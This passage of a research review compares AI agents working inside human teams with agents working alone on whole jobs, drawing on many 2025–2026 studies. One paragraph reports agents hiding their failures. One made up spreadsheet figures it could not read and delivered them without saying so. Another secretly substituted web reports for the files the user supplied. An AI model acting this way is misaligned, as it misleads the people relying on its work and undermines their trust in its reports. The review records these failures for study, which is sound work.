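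The agent's developers co-wrote the paper with independent researchers who have the same employer. The researchers chose the participants and analysed the interviews without the developers, who saw only the findings and anonymous quotations. Researchers who share an employer with the developers are more likely to understate failures than exaggerate them, so the reported failures are fairly credible. The study cannot establish how common they were, because it relied on what people recalled. It also did not measure output, so it cannot show whether teams with the agent produced more or better work.

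### Why memory and privacy conflict

One of Team Agent's mistakes happened even though its permissions worked correctly. A participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder and did not want anyone to see it yet. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the participant said it was looking good, and the agent posted the link. The agent had permission to open the file, but no setting marked the poster as not ready to share.

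The developers had anticipated some of these problems, so they kept the agent's one-to-one conversations out of the context it used in group chats and let teams add a "#NoAgent" tag to any message or document it should not read. Qadri and colleagues found that separating the conversations protected privacy but made the agent less useful. One participant compared it with a human programme manager, who is told things in private so that they can act on them in the group without repeating them. Team Agent could not do this because it had no access in the group to what it had learned in private.

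Giving the agent one memory for all its chats, instead of separate ones, risks exposing private information. Participants in teams that used the agent this way worried that something it learned among 20 people would surface in front of 1,500. One group of team leaders wanted an agent that would know everything said in their private channel and have the discretion not to repeat it. They did not trust this agent to be discreet, so they discussed hiring where it could not read.

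Even a discreet agent might reveal private information by acting on it. Suppose the lawyer tells it privately that a customer has complained about an exposed address. If the agent then removes the word "safe" from the announcement, the marketer will probably ask why, and refusing to explain would itself be a hint. Leaving the word in would mean ignoring the lawyer's warning.

More detailed rules would not fully solve this, because people disagree about the rules themselves. One participant said that even engineers sometimes could not tell which information to share widely and which to keep within the team. A personal assistant largely avoids the conflict because it serves one person. An autonomous worker also avoids it if all its information comes from one brief, although whoever writes the brief still has to decide what to include.

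### Proposed remedies

Qadri and colleagues propose several remedies, none of which the study tested. The first is to give agents their own kind of permissions in shared software, label their actions visibly, and make those actions simple to reverse. Most office software is built for users who can explain and undo their own changes. When Team Agent made a series of mistaken edits to a document, people could not easily isolate them and roll them back.

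Such permissions would make mistakes less harmful, and Claude Tag already includes parts of this approach, such as separate accounts and a log. They would help less with an embarrassing disclosure, because colleagues would remember what they had seen even after it was reversed.

Another of the paper's recommendations is to give agents autonomy in stages. A team would start the agent on small tasks and allow it more initiative as it proves reliable, as it might with a new employee. Two teams improvised a similar approach by limiting the agent to low-stakes work where they could correct its errors. Staged autonomy is harder with an agent because its abilities are uneven across tasks, a pattern known as the jagged frontier. A new employee who handles ten easy tasks well can probably manage a slightly harder one, but an agent that is excellent at debugging may still make the mistake of tagging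 the vice-president. A team would therefore have to extend trust one type of task at a time.

Anthropic gives partly different advice. It says the teams that benefit most from Claude Tag grant generous access at the start and reduce it later, although it also suggests beginning with a few channels. The two recommendations are compatible in principle, since an agent can read widely and still wait for instructions. But the poster shows the risk of reading widely, and a company that charges by usage has an interest in broad access.

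Finally, Qadri and colleagues want teams to choose their own agent rather than have management impose one. People who felt they had chosen Team Agent were more patient with its mistakes. Every member had to sign a consent form before the deployment, and the agent was supposed to message only people who had agreed to it. But one participant felt the agent had been "thrust upon us", and another did not remember anyone agreeing to private messages. Signing a form at the start may not be enough to make people feel they chose the agent, especially when a team administrator controls the settings.

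### What teams lose between sessions

Even an agent that people accept can lose track of why they decided something. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Microsoft researchers Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in three settings where people and AI worked together over several months: a scientific team, a machine-learning team and the researchers' own workplace. None had an agent quite like Claude Tag, but in two of them people and agents worked from a common store of files, a central part of a shared layer.

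The scientific team is the closest match to a team of specialists, because its members' expertise ranged from biology and statistics to data infrastructure and engineering. The researchers followed four members from March to June 2026 by interviewing them, observing five working sessions and reading some of their chats with Microsoft's Copilot. The team kept notes, data definitions and earlier work in a shared folder that both people and agents could use.

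Before starting an analysis, the members often gathered around one screen while the agent asked them structured questions, one at a time. Three people gave different answers to one question and had not realised until then that they disagreed. The launch team's agent could likewise ask whether "off by default" applied to existing users, which would expose the engineer's misunderstanding before anybody wrote code.

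The software accepted input from only one person at a time. One member typed while the others talked, and much of what they said never reached the agent or the files. These discussions improved the team's common understanding, but the system often had no record of them. At hand-offs, members passed on code and analyses that showed what someone had done but often not why. Checking one result could require several kinds of expertise, and the files rarely showed who needed to check which part.

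The machine-learning team, with seven participants, lost its common understanding between meetings. Members believed they were working toward the same goal but interpreted its priorities slightly differently, and they often noticed only at the next meeting. They reported that coding agents made this worse by increasing the team's output beyond what any one person understood.

The researchers tried to record nearly everything in their own workplace. By the time they wrote the paper, their records included transcripts of 186 meetings, along with written goals and plans for the agents to follow. The team did not update the goals as its thinking changed. Because the agents consulted those goals first, they could work from intentions the team had already abandoned. Recording more would not have fixed this, since the newer thinking was often already in the transcripts.

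These findings limit the shared agent's advantage over a design file, because the thread preserves the lawyer's reason only if the lawyer types it there. If the four specialists settle the matter aloud in a meeting, the agent may receive only the conclusion. If they later change their minds, the lawyer's old message still looks as authoritative as before. Team Agent had the same problem with old documents.

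Lindley and colleagues draw their evidence from two small teams and their own experience, and they used AI to help analyse it. They present the cases as illustrations and do not compare them with teams that used personal assistants or an autonomous worker. Still, the reasons behind decisions were lost in all three settings, even though people in two of them had deliberately tried to build a shared record.

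The researchers suggest that software should prompt people to check that they share the same understanding before steps that are hard to reverse or that pass responsibility to someone else. In the launch, the agent could change a caption without asking anyone, but before emailing the announcement to customers it would ask the lawyer whether the rule on existing users still holds. Nobody has tested whether an agent can reliably tell when to ask. An agent that asks too rarely could send the announcement with the old rule, but the lawyer will start approving without reading if it asks too often.

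## How well AI does whole jobs alone

An AI that works alone never has to decide when to interrupt a specialist, such as a lawyer. This saves time if the finished work is good. If it isn't, the outcome depends largely on whether the person who receives the work can tell.

### From the brief to the finished result

To delegate the fitness app launch to an agent, the product manager writes a brief and attaches the brand guidelines, the code and the current privacy policy. The agent then plans the steps, such as drawing the screen, changing the code, and writing the legal memo and the campaign. It carries out the plan with software tools, looking at the result of each action before choosing the next. It checks its work by running tests or opening the finished screen, then delivers the files, which the product manager accepts or sends back.

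*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tests AI agents on freelance projects. Each agent gets a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a fixed budget. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, a separate critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The worker agent revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out.

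An agent may lack context from the start. The product manager includes only what seems relevant, and someone who knows no law may not think to mention home addresses. When the agent plans the work, it fills each gap with an assumption. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, observed that people often reread their instructions partway through a long task, which may protect them from false assumptions. The agents in the study sometimes misread what the user wanted, for example by grouping figures by date when nobody had asked for that. One agent, Manus, checked with the user more often than the others, but an agent that does this isn't working entirely alone.

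Self-checking rarely exposes a fact missing from the brief, because the agent and its critic both check the work against that brief. If the product manager never said what the default for sharing should be, a screen with sharing switched on passes. Tests don't help when the agent writes them from the same assumption. The first real chance to notice the mistake comes at acceptance, and by then the screen, the code, the memo and the campaign all depend on that assumption. The agent can redo them quickly, but only if somebody spots the problem.

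### People and agents on the same tasks

Wang and colleagues published their comparison of human and agent workers in October 2025. They used a US government database of occupations to identify five skills that recur in computer work: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They chose 16 tasks that use these skills and that, by their estimate, represent 71.9 per cent of the daily activities in 287 occupations. For each task they hired three experienced freelancers, who could use any software they liked, including AI. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

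The researchers recorded every click, keystroke and screen in 48 human runs and 64 agent runs. Software divided each run into steps with a purpose, such as "clean the data", so that the researchers could match people's steps with the agents' steps. People and agents took much the same steps in nearly the same order. But the agents wrote programs for almost everything, even logos and slides, while people mostly used visual software that showed them the work as they made it.

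On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time. The paper's introduction describes agents as 88.3 to 96.6 per cent faster, but the higher figure is the reduction in the number of actions, and the recordings divided human actions more finely than those of agents. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, which is 96.2 and 90.4 per cent less. Those prices exclude the time a person would spend checking the work, so whether any saving remains depends on how often the work is wrong and how long a check takes.

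The agents' work was often wrong. Their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent below those of the freelancers, and some of their failures looked like successes. One agent had to enter bills into a spreadsheet but could not read the images, so it made up plausible amounts and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this. Another could not extract figures from the company reports the user had supplied, so it used reports it found on the web instead. Wang and colleagues suspect that training may encourage such behaviour by rewarding agents for producing an output without checking how they produced it.

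The study also found that people who handed a whole task to AI tools took 17.7 per cent longer than people who used none, largely because they had to review and debug the result. People who used AI for a single step were 24.3 per cent faster. These results seem to favour the personal assistant over the autonomous worker, but the slowdown is based on only about three runs, since about a quarter of the 48 human runs involved AI and a quarter of those used it to automate the task. The people who automated also tended to have less expertise in the task, which may have slowed them down.

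All four agents ran on models that are more than a year old. A larger and harder test is the best source for newer results.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the research group Scale Labs, comes close to testing AI as an autonomous worker. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and returns a finished product. Three trained evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

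When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 per cent and Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent. Anthropic's Fable 5 has the highest score, 15.8 per cent, though the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported it as 16.1 per cent when it covered the update in July 2026. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

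Better equipment accounts for part of the rise. The first agents had no critic and could spend up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 had a critic and could spend up to $150. If it had spent the full $150 every time, the attempts behind each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the $633 that clients paid on average for the original work. The actual cost was lower because most runs stayed below the limit, and a client can reduce it further by not sending the agent work it usually fails. Even so, an accepted project costs much more than a single attempt.

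An analysis of the early failures found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of them, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7 per cent and faulty files in 17.6 per cent. In 14.8 per cent the work was inconsistent, for example when a house changed shape between two views. Newer models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Fable 5's engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

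A product manager who looked only at the picture would have accepted that bathroom. AI reviewers are prone to similar mistakes. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it to match the human pass rate of about 3 per cent on earlier models. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as human evaluators did, though it ranked the models correctly. According to the Center, this happened because a judge has to open the project in professional software and operate it well, a skill the agents themselves lack.

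The agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken the freelancer longer. Transcribing music is quick for a professional, but current models still fail at it, while they can do in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A firm therefore can't avoid failures by delegating only short jobs.

The index does little to test how agents handle missing context. Scale Labs discarded projects with incomplete materials and excluded work that requires direct contact with the client, so the brief and the files should contain whatever the agent needs. For this reason, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even high scores on the index and two similar tests would not imply the full automation of digital professions. Nearly all the failures on the index therefore happened under conditions that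 were easier for a lone worker than those in an ordinary office.

### What the AI laboratories report

AI companies use agents in their own work more heavily than most firms do, and three have published figures on how much that work still depends on people. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates from November. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

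Success varied widely with the type of task. Agents succeeded unaided 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Both kinds of work belong to the same company, so the uneven ability known as the "jagged frontier" can occur within one research department. A launch also needs several tasks to go right. If it had four tasks and an agent had an independent 79 per cent chance of succeeding at each, all four would succeed only about 39 per cent of the time.

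OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned which tasks suit agents, the success rate would rise even without better models. If they started handing over more ambitious tasks, the rate would understate how much the models improved. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

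OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a clearer picture of what those humans do. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the rates may not hold for work that is hard to judge.

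The September report also contains a small piece of evidence about specialists. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers apparently took routine problems to an agent instead of a colleague, which spares the researcher and the colleague a hand-off. The colleague may also hear less about what is going wrong.

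In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Human involvement appears higher at Google DeepMind, where AI wrote most of the production code but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026).

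The three figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked. OpenAI counted tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate, Anthropic estimated a share of all its research, and DeepMind counted individual code changes. Unaided AI work is not the majority in any of the three. All three figures also come from companies that sell AI. They cover a kind of work in which a failed test or a bad training curve quickly exposes many mistakes, whereas a legal memo has no equivalent check.

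### One scientist and a team of agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate case, in which agents did most of the work but a person took part throughout. The researchers used a powerful X-ray source at Brookhaven National Laboratory to map how nanoparticles pack together in thin films. In such experiments, software analyses each measurement and chooses where to take the next one. Setting up the software normally requires three experts, in measurement, analysis and optimisation, to coordinate their schedules. Here a single scientist directed a lead agent, which passed tasks to other agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next point and displayed the results.

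A basic setup at this instrument used to take about six hours, but with the agents it took one scientist around two. When the scientist asked for a change, such as a new objective, the median time to the first measurement of the altered experiment was 22 minutes. Previously, complex changes sometimes had to wait months for the next visit. The difference is large, though this is not a controlled comparison because the earlier times describe past practice.

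The researchers used AI models to classify every message from three sessions, which together lasted more than 50 active hours. The scientist produced less than 1 per cent of the text, but wrote 58 to 72 per cent of the messages written mainly to propose an idea and 52 to 74 per cent of those written mainly to ask a question.

Counting individual ideas, rather than messages that were mainly ideas, changes the shares. In the third session, the lead agent wrote only 42 such messages but made 283 proposals, many of them inside other messages. When each idea is counted, the scientist contributed 20 to 21 per cent and the lead agent about half. Of the scientist's ideas, 48 to 61 per cent led to a change in the code, compared with 36 to 45 per cent of the lead agent's.

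The scientist also caught errors that the agents had missed, often by looking at the plotted results. In one case, the instrument should have been able to take measurements 0.01 millimetres apart, and the lead agent confirmed that setting. The scientist then noticed on the map that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid, and another agent found and fixed the fault in the program. Without the scientist, the agents would probably have carried on, because their own check had passed. The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten.

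These experiments involved one scientist and one instrument, and none ran without a person, so they can't show how much worse the agents would have done alone. Human annotators agreed only moderately on the main purpose of each message, so the shares of messages classed as ideas or questions are approximate. The agents also weren't a shared layer, because only one person directed them. The experiments suggest that agents can take over much of the coordination among three technical experts but still rely on someone who understands the science.

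### The case for letting AI work alone

Advocates of the autonomous worker can point to its rapid improvement. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about nine months, and OpenAI's estimate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, finds fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research and adds that these are getting harder to measure. A firm that designs its teams around the failures seen in July 2026 may be preparing for problems that will soon be rare.

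Prices are falling too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. When attempts are that cheap, failure matters less. A firm can commission five versions of the route-sharing feature and keep the best one, which would usually be too expensive with human teams. It can also pay for more rounds with a critic, which the Center for AI Safety found improves results.

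People who work with agents every day value them highly. In a hypothetical survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. But these researchers steer their agents and step in when necessary, so their enthusiasm supports using agents in general more than it supports letting them work alone.

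An AI working alone also removes the hand-offs between people, along with misunderstandings like the one over the lawyer's two-word email. This reasoning, taken to its limit, leads to firms staffed entirely by AI.

The missing-context objection applies to people as well. Clients send briefs to freelancers who know nothing about their company, and much of the resulting work is usable. An agent can also read far more of a firm's files than a freelancer has time to. If the product manager gives it access to the legal department's folder and lets it ask a few questions first, it may start the job better informed than any of the four specialists. This is probably the best reply to the objection, though it only covers knowledge that somebody has written down or thinks to mention.

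### Failures of ability and failures of context

One way to tell the two apart is to give the agent the missing information and see whether it then succeeds. Wang and colleagues did something close to this with two of the failed tasks. When they described how a person had handled the bills, opening them one at a time and copying out the figures, the agent completed the task correctly. Its earlier failure, which had looked like a vision problem, was therefore partly due to not knowing a sensible method.

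A similar description did not help Manus when it got stuck finding files in a set of folders. It seemed to have the right procedure but couldn't carry it out. After a person did that one step for it by collecting the files, Manus finished the analysis correctly and 68.7 per cent faster than the person working alone.

Most failures on the Remote Labor Index also come from a lack of ability. A truncated video or a corrupt file is wrong no matter what the client left out of the brief. Better models should make these failures rarer, and rising scores suggest they already have.

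Some omissions are harder to classify. When Wang and colleagues asked for a company web page, two of the three freelancers made one that also worked on phones and tablets, while every agent built for laptops only. The instructions didn't mention phones, but the freelancers knew that clients usually expect pages to work on them. A better model could learn this too, because it is common knowledge in the trade. Anyone who thinks carefully about maps could likewise foresee the runner's front door, so an agent that misses it lacks ability more than context.

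A stronger model doesn't help with facts that exist only inside the firm. Suppose the lawyer had promised a regulator in a meeting that the company would never switch sharing on for existing users without asking them. No model could infer that promise from the brief, so a stronger one would produce a more polished campaign that still broke it.

Both kinds of failure are hard to see in a finished product. Luthra and colleagues cite an audit by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah of AI systems that carry out scientific research, which found that failures were often hard to detect from the final paper alone. Reviewers with the full working record and the code did much better. When the failure is a missing fact, even the record helps only a reader who knows that fact. The agent could attach a list of several dozen assumptions to the finished launch, including "sharing on for existing users". The lawyer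 would stop at that line, but the product manager would have no particular reason to.

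## What experiments show when AI joins a team

Keeping the lawyer on the team costs money, so a firm will want to know how much a second specialist adds once a colleague has AI. Researchers have studied versions of this question with company employees, paid online workers and simulated people. Most compared people with and without AI, and few also measured how the AI performed alone.

### One specialist with AI against two specialists

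The most relevant test took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) between May and July 2024. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (*The Cybernetic Teammate*, 2026) randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one research and development (R&D) specialist and one commercial specialist, because P&G normally starts new products with small teams that mix these roles.

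The employees spent a day in a virtual workshop on a real problem from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. They had to propose a new product, package, advertising approach or way of selling in shops. Those given AI used a chat tool built on GPT-4, after an hour of training. Pairs met online, and one member shared a screen and submitted the proposal. Evaluators with backgrounds in business and technology then scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or whether they had used AI.

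The table gives average quality in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores varied among people who worked alone without AI.

| Who worked on the proposal | Proposals | Average quality compared with one person without AI | Share rated in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two specialists | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
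| Two specialists with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

A person with AI did about as well as two specialists without it. Adding AI raised a lone person's score by about 9.6 per cent, while adding a colleague raised it by about 6.3 per cent. Once a person had AI, adding a second specialist raised average quality by only 0.02.

The evidence that AI helped pairs is weaker. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.24). With only 241 pairs in total, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

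Dell'Acqua and colleagues use these numbers to estimate how far AI replaces a teammate. AI raised the quality of one person's work by 0.37 and of a pair's by 0.15. They reason that about 40 per cent of the individual's gain is help that a pair would also get, and that the other 60 per cent replaces what a teammate would have contributed. They call the split indicative, and it is very rough, because the true gain for pairs could be zero or twice the estimate.

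The AI users also wrote much longer proposals, around 900 words compared with about 380 from people working alone without AI, and evaluators may have rewarded the extra detail. The researchers found no link between length and quality among the proposals written without AI, but those were all fairly short, so the finding may not hold for longer ones. AI had also improved the list of ideas that participants drew up before they developed one into a full proposal, which is better evidence that the gain in quality didn't come only from length.

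People also enjoyed the work more with AI. Individuals with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement during the task than individuals without it (by 0.46 standard deviations). Compared with that same group without AI, the rise was 0.64 standard deviations larger for pairs with AI and 0.27 larger for pairs without it. Participants were reacting to a single day with a tool that many had used little, so some of the excitement might fade.

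### What happened to the differences between specialists

The evaluators also rated how technical each proposal was. Among people who worked alone without AI, R&D staff leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards market-focused ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Proposals from pairs without AI clustered at the technical and commercial ends of the range, and the researchers suspect that the more influential member's view prevailed. Proposals from pairs with AI were spread more evenly.

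AI was especially useful to employees who seldom work on new products. Without AI, two of them working together did no better than one working alone. One working alone with AI gained 0.32 standard deviations, about as much as a pair gained from including someone with more experience.

These results support the claim that AI can supply part of what a colleague from another department would, but they provide less evidence on whether it supplies that colleague's expertise. A rating of how technical a proposal is does not measure whether its technical claims are right, and the evaluators' separate scores for feasibility did not differ significantly between the conditions. An R&D specialist with AI may write a sensible page about pricing without knowing that the commercial department tried the same price last year. A designer with AI could add a section on privacy to the plan for route sharing,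 but the workshop doesn't show whether it would mention runners' front doors, because nobody had to build, approve or sell what they proposed.

### Picking the best idea

Before writing a full proposal, each person or pair listed five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 37 per cent for individuals and pairs who used AI. Random choice would pick the best idea about 20 per cent of the time. The AI users still ended up with better ideas because the five they listed were better.

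Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest two explanations. AI tends to agree with its users, while a colleague raises objections, and people may examine an idea less closely when they didn't come up with it. This analysis was not one of the main planned tests, and some participants may never have asked the AI which idea to choose. Even so, the result fits the argument that specialists add judgment by challenging each other. A team could have AI produce the options and then have people discuss which to choose, though no group in the experiment worked that way.

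A second specialist also seemed to help produce outstanding proposals. Pairs with AI placed 15 per cent of their proposals in the top tenth, about twice the share for individuals with AI, though the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). A firm that launches only its few best ideas may therefore have good reason to keep both specialists. A firm that needs many competent proposals would probably do as well, and more cheaply, with one person and AI.

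In a large share of the AI users' proposals, over three-quarters of the sentences came from the AI almost word for word. The experiment did not have evaluators judge proposals that GPT-4 had written by itself, though that would have been the obvious next step. P&G gave money to the Harvard institute involved in the research, and one of the authors had earlier been a paid consultant for the company, although they state that they kept full intellectual independence.

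### A human partner or an AI partner

The AI at P&G answered typed questions, while the one tested by Ju and Aral (2026) in *Collaborating with AI Agents* could act directly on the shared work. In October 2024 they recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each a human or AI partner. The final sample had 2,234 people. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report, with a chance of a $100 prize for good ones.

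The AI partner ran on GPT-4o. Every ten seconds, the software prompted it with the current state of the screen and let it send a message, edit the text, choose or generate an image, or wait. It could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished advertisement. Ju and Aral did not tell participants which kind of partner they had, but almost everyone with an AI guessed correctly.

The teams produced 11,024 advertisements. People with an AI partner made about 5.8 each, 50 per cent more than the 3.9 made by people with a human partner. But two people made about 7.6 between them, so replacing one with AI lowered the team's total by roughly a quarter. The replacement is worthwhile if the second person has more valuable work to do elsewhere.

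The experiment had no group of people working alone, which makes the 50 per cent figure hard to interpret. A person working alone might also have made five or six advertisements. In that case the AI would not have increased output, and the human partners would have slowed each other down. Ju and Aral point to earlier studies in which AI made individuals more productive, so this is unlikely, but their data can't rule it out.

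Another 1,168 people rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. An AI partner raised the average rating for text by 0.32 points and lowered the average for images by 0.14, an example of the jagged frontier within a single small job. Texts made with AI were also more alike than those of human pairs. Ju and Aral converted each text into numbers representing its meaning, and the texts made with AI lay much closer to their group's average. The similarity does little harm if a company needs one advertisement, but it matters if the company wants several different campaigns to choose from.

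Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in the share of people who clicked, the cost per click or the time readers spent on the report. The margin of error for clicks, however, allows for a difference of around 5 per cent.

### Effects of the partner and habits of the person

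Participants were assigned partners at random, so the differences in quantity, ratings and uniformity are effects of having an AI partner. Having an AI partner also changed how people worked. Participants with one sent 56 per cent more messages and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. More of their messages concerned the task, and fewer were friendly or emotional. The AI wrote 58 per cent of the text in its teams, whereas a human partner wrote half on average.

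Among people with an AI partner, those who delegated more of the writing to it received higher ratings for text but not clearly for images. They also submitted fewer advertisements, and the wording was more uniform. Delegation may have caused these differences, but the amount each person delegated was not randomly assigned. People who delegate a lot may also have more experience with AI, less interest in the task or less confidence in their own writing, and any of these could affect the results.

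The same caution applies to advice about how to talk to AI. Ju and Aral state in their abstract that messages focused on the task "produced higher productivity" in teams with AI, but their detailed figures support a weaker claim. In human pairs, people who sent a larger share of such messages made fewer advertisements. In teams with AI this disadvantage disappeared, but a person who wrote only about the task made just half an advertisement or so more than one who never wrote about it. The link with quality was stronger, at about a third of a point for text. Ju and Aral also describe these analyses as correlational. The results therefore give managers no good reason to expect better work from telling staff to stop thanking the AI.

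Their explanation of the live test also relies on differences in text quality, which the experiment did not randomly assign. Advertisements with better-rated text attracted more clicks, and from this Ju and Aral calculate that AI partners raised clicks by about 1 per cent through better writing. This assumes that the text itself caused the extra clicks, but a person who writes well may also choose a more suitable image.

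Ju and Aral co-founded the company that develops the software used in the experiment, according to *Pairit* (2026), their paper describing that software. This gives them more reason to promote the software than to favour AI partners over human ones.

### Whether people improve on AI working alone

Other experiments have included the AI-only condition that these two lack, mostly with simpler tasks. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples). But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

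*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on working with AI, gives an example from that meta-analysis. In one judgment task, people working alone were right 55 per cent of the time, people with AI 69 per cent and the AI alone 73 per cent. Working with the AI made people much more accurate, but using the AI alone would have produced more correct answers.

According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), combining people with AI reduced performance on decisions but improved it on creating content. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both. The review covered studies from 2020 to 2023, mostly of older systems that predict or classify. The overall loss was no longer clear among the most recent studies, which gave some reason to expect that newer AI would combine with people more successfully.

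A later meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), does not support this. It updates itself, using AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the numbers. The release of 26 October 2026 contains 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but they again did worse than the better of the person and the AI, by 0.35. Leaving out the experiments with unusual results reduces that loss to 0.20.

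The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first, because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. It also sets a demanding standard, since the researchers know afterwards whether the person or the AI was better, while a firm has to guess beforehand and will often be wrong because AI's ability varies unevenly between tasks. Picking the higher of two measured scores also slightly overstates the winner's ability, since some of its lead may be luck. The review accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the AI in it is probably weaker than what firms can buy now. On decisions, where AI alone already did much better than people, stronger models might increase the loss from combining the two.

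The method itself could introduce errors. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An AI model from a different developer found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it checked. The researchers consider these checks a first test and want larger, independent ones.

One of the researchers' exploratory findings is relevant to specialised teams. When the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, the results were better, compared both with people alone and with the better of the person or the AI. This fits the idea that each should do what it does best. But the researchers examined many features separately without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

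The review collects experiments in which a person works with AI on a task, so it is mainly relevant to the choice between a personal assistant and an autonomous worker. A specialist who adds little to AI when both attempt the same task might still add something to a team, because team members contribute different skills. For example, a lawyer can contribute legal knowledge to a screen that a designer has drawn.

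### How extra members can lower the result

Even members with something to contribute can make a team worse if their contributions don't reach the final product. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) studied this in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, using simulations with no human participants. An AI agent answered 38 questions about archaeological data, such as in which century copper first reached a peak. It worked either alone or with one or two simulated people, also played by AI. The researchers instructed one of these to act like a data analyst and the other like a researcher who checks that the answer fits the question. They ran 13 arrangements three times on every question, for a total of 1,482 sessions.

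On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.71 alone, 0.69 with the data analyst, 0.68 with the researcher and 0.63 with both. In one session, the data analyst asked for broader evidence on copper, but the agent didn't have to act on this. The team placed the first peak in the 9th century BCE, but the reference answer was the 35th century BCE.

Kotalwar and colleagues then gave the teams two aids. The first was a shared memory, in which the members wrote down before starting who knew what, who would check what and what evidence the answer needed. Everyone could consult these notes later. The second was a set of approval gates, which stopped certain actions until a named member agreed. The team decided which actions needed approval and from whom.

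The three-member team scored 0.76 with both aids, 0.69 with shared memory alone, and 0.64 with gates alone when the researchers had chosen the approvers in advance. The aids seem to work best together, since a team has to know who understands a subject before it can decide who should approve work on it. They also raised the team's average number of messages per session from 6 to 18, while the amount of other work hardly changed.

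The rise from 0.63 to 0.76 is the clearest result. The well-organised team scored only 0.05 higher than the agent working alone, which is about the standard error on each score, so the simulations don't establish that such a team beats a lone AI.

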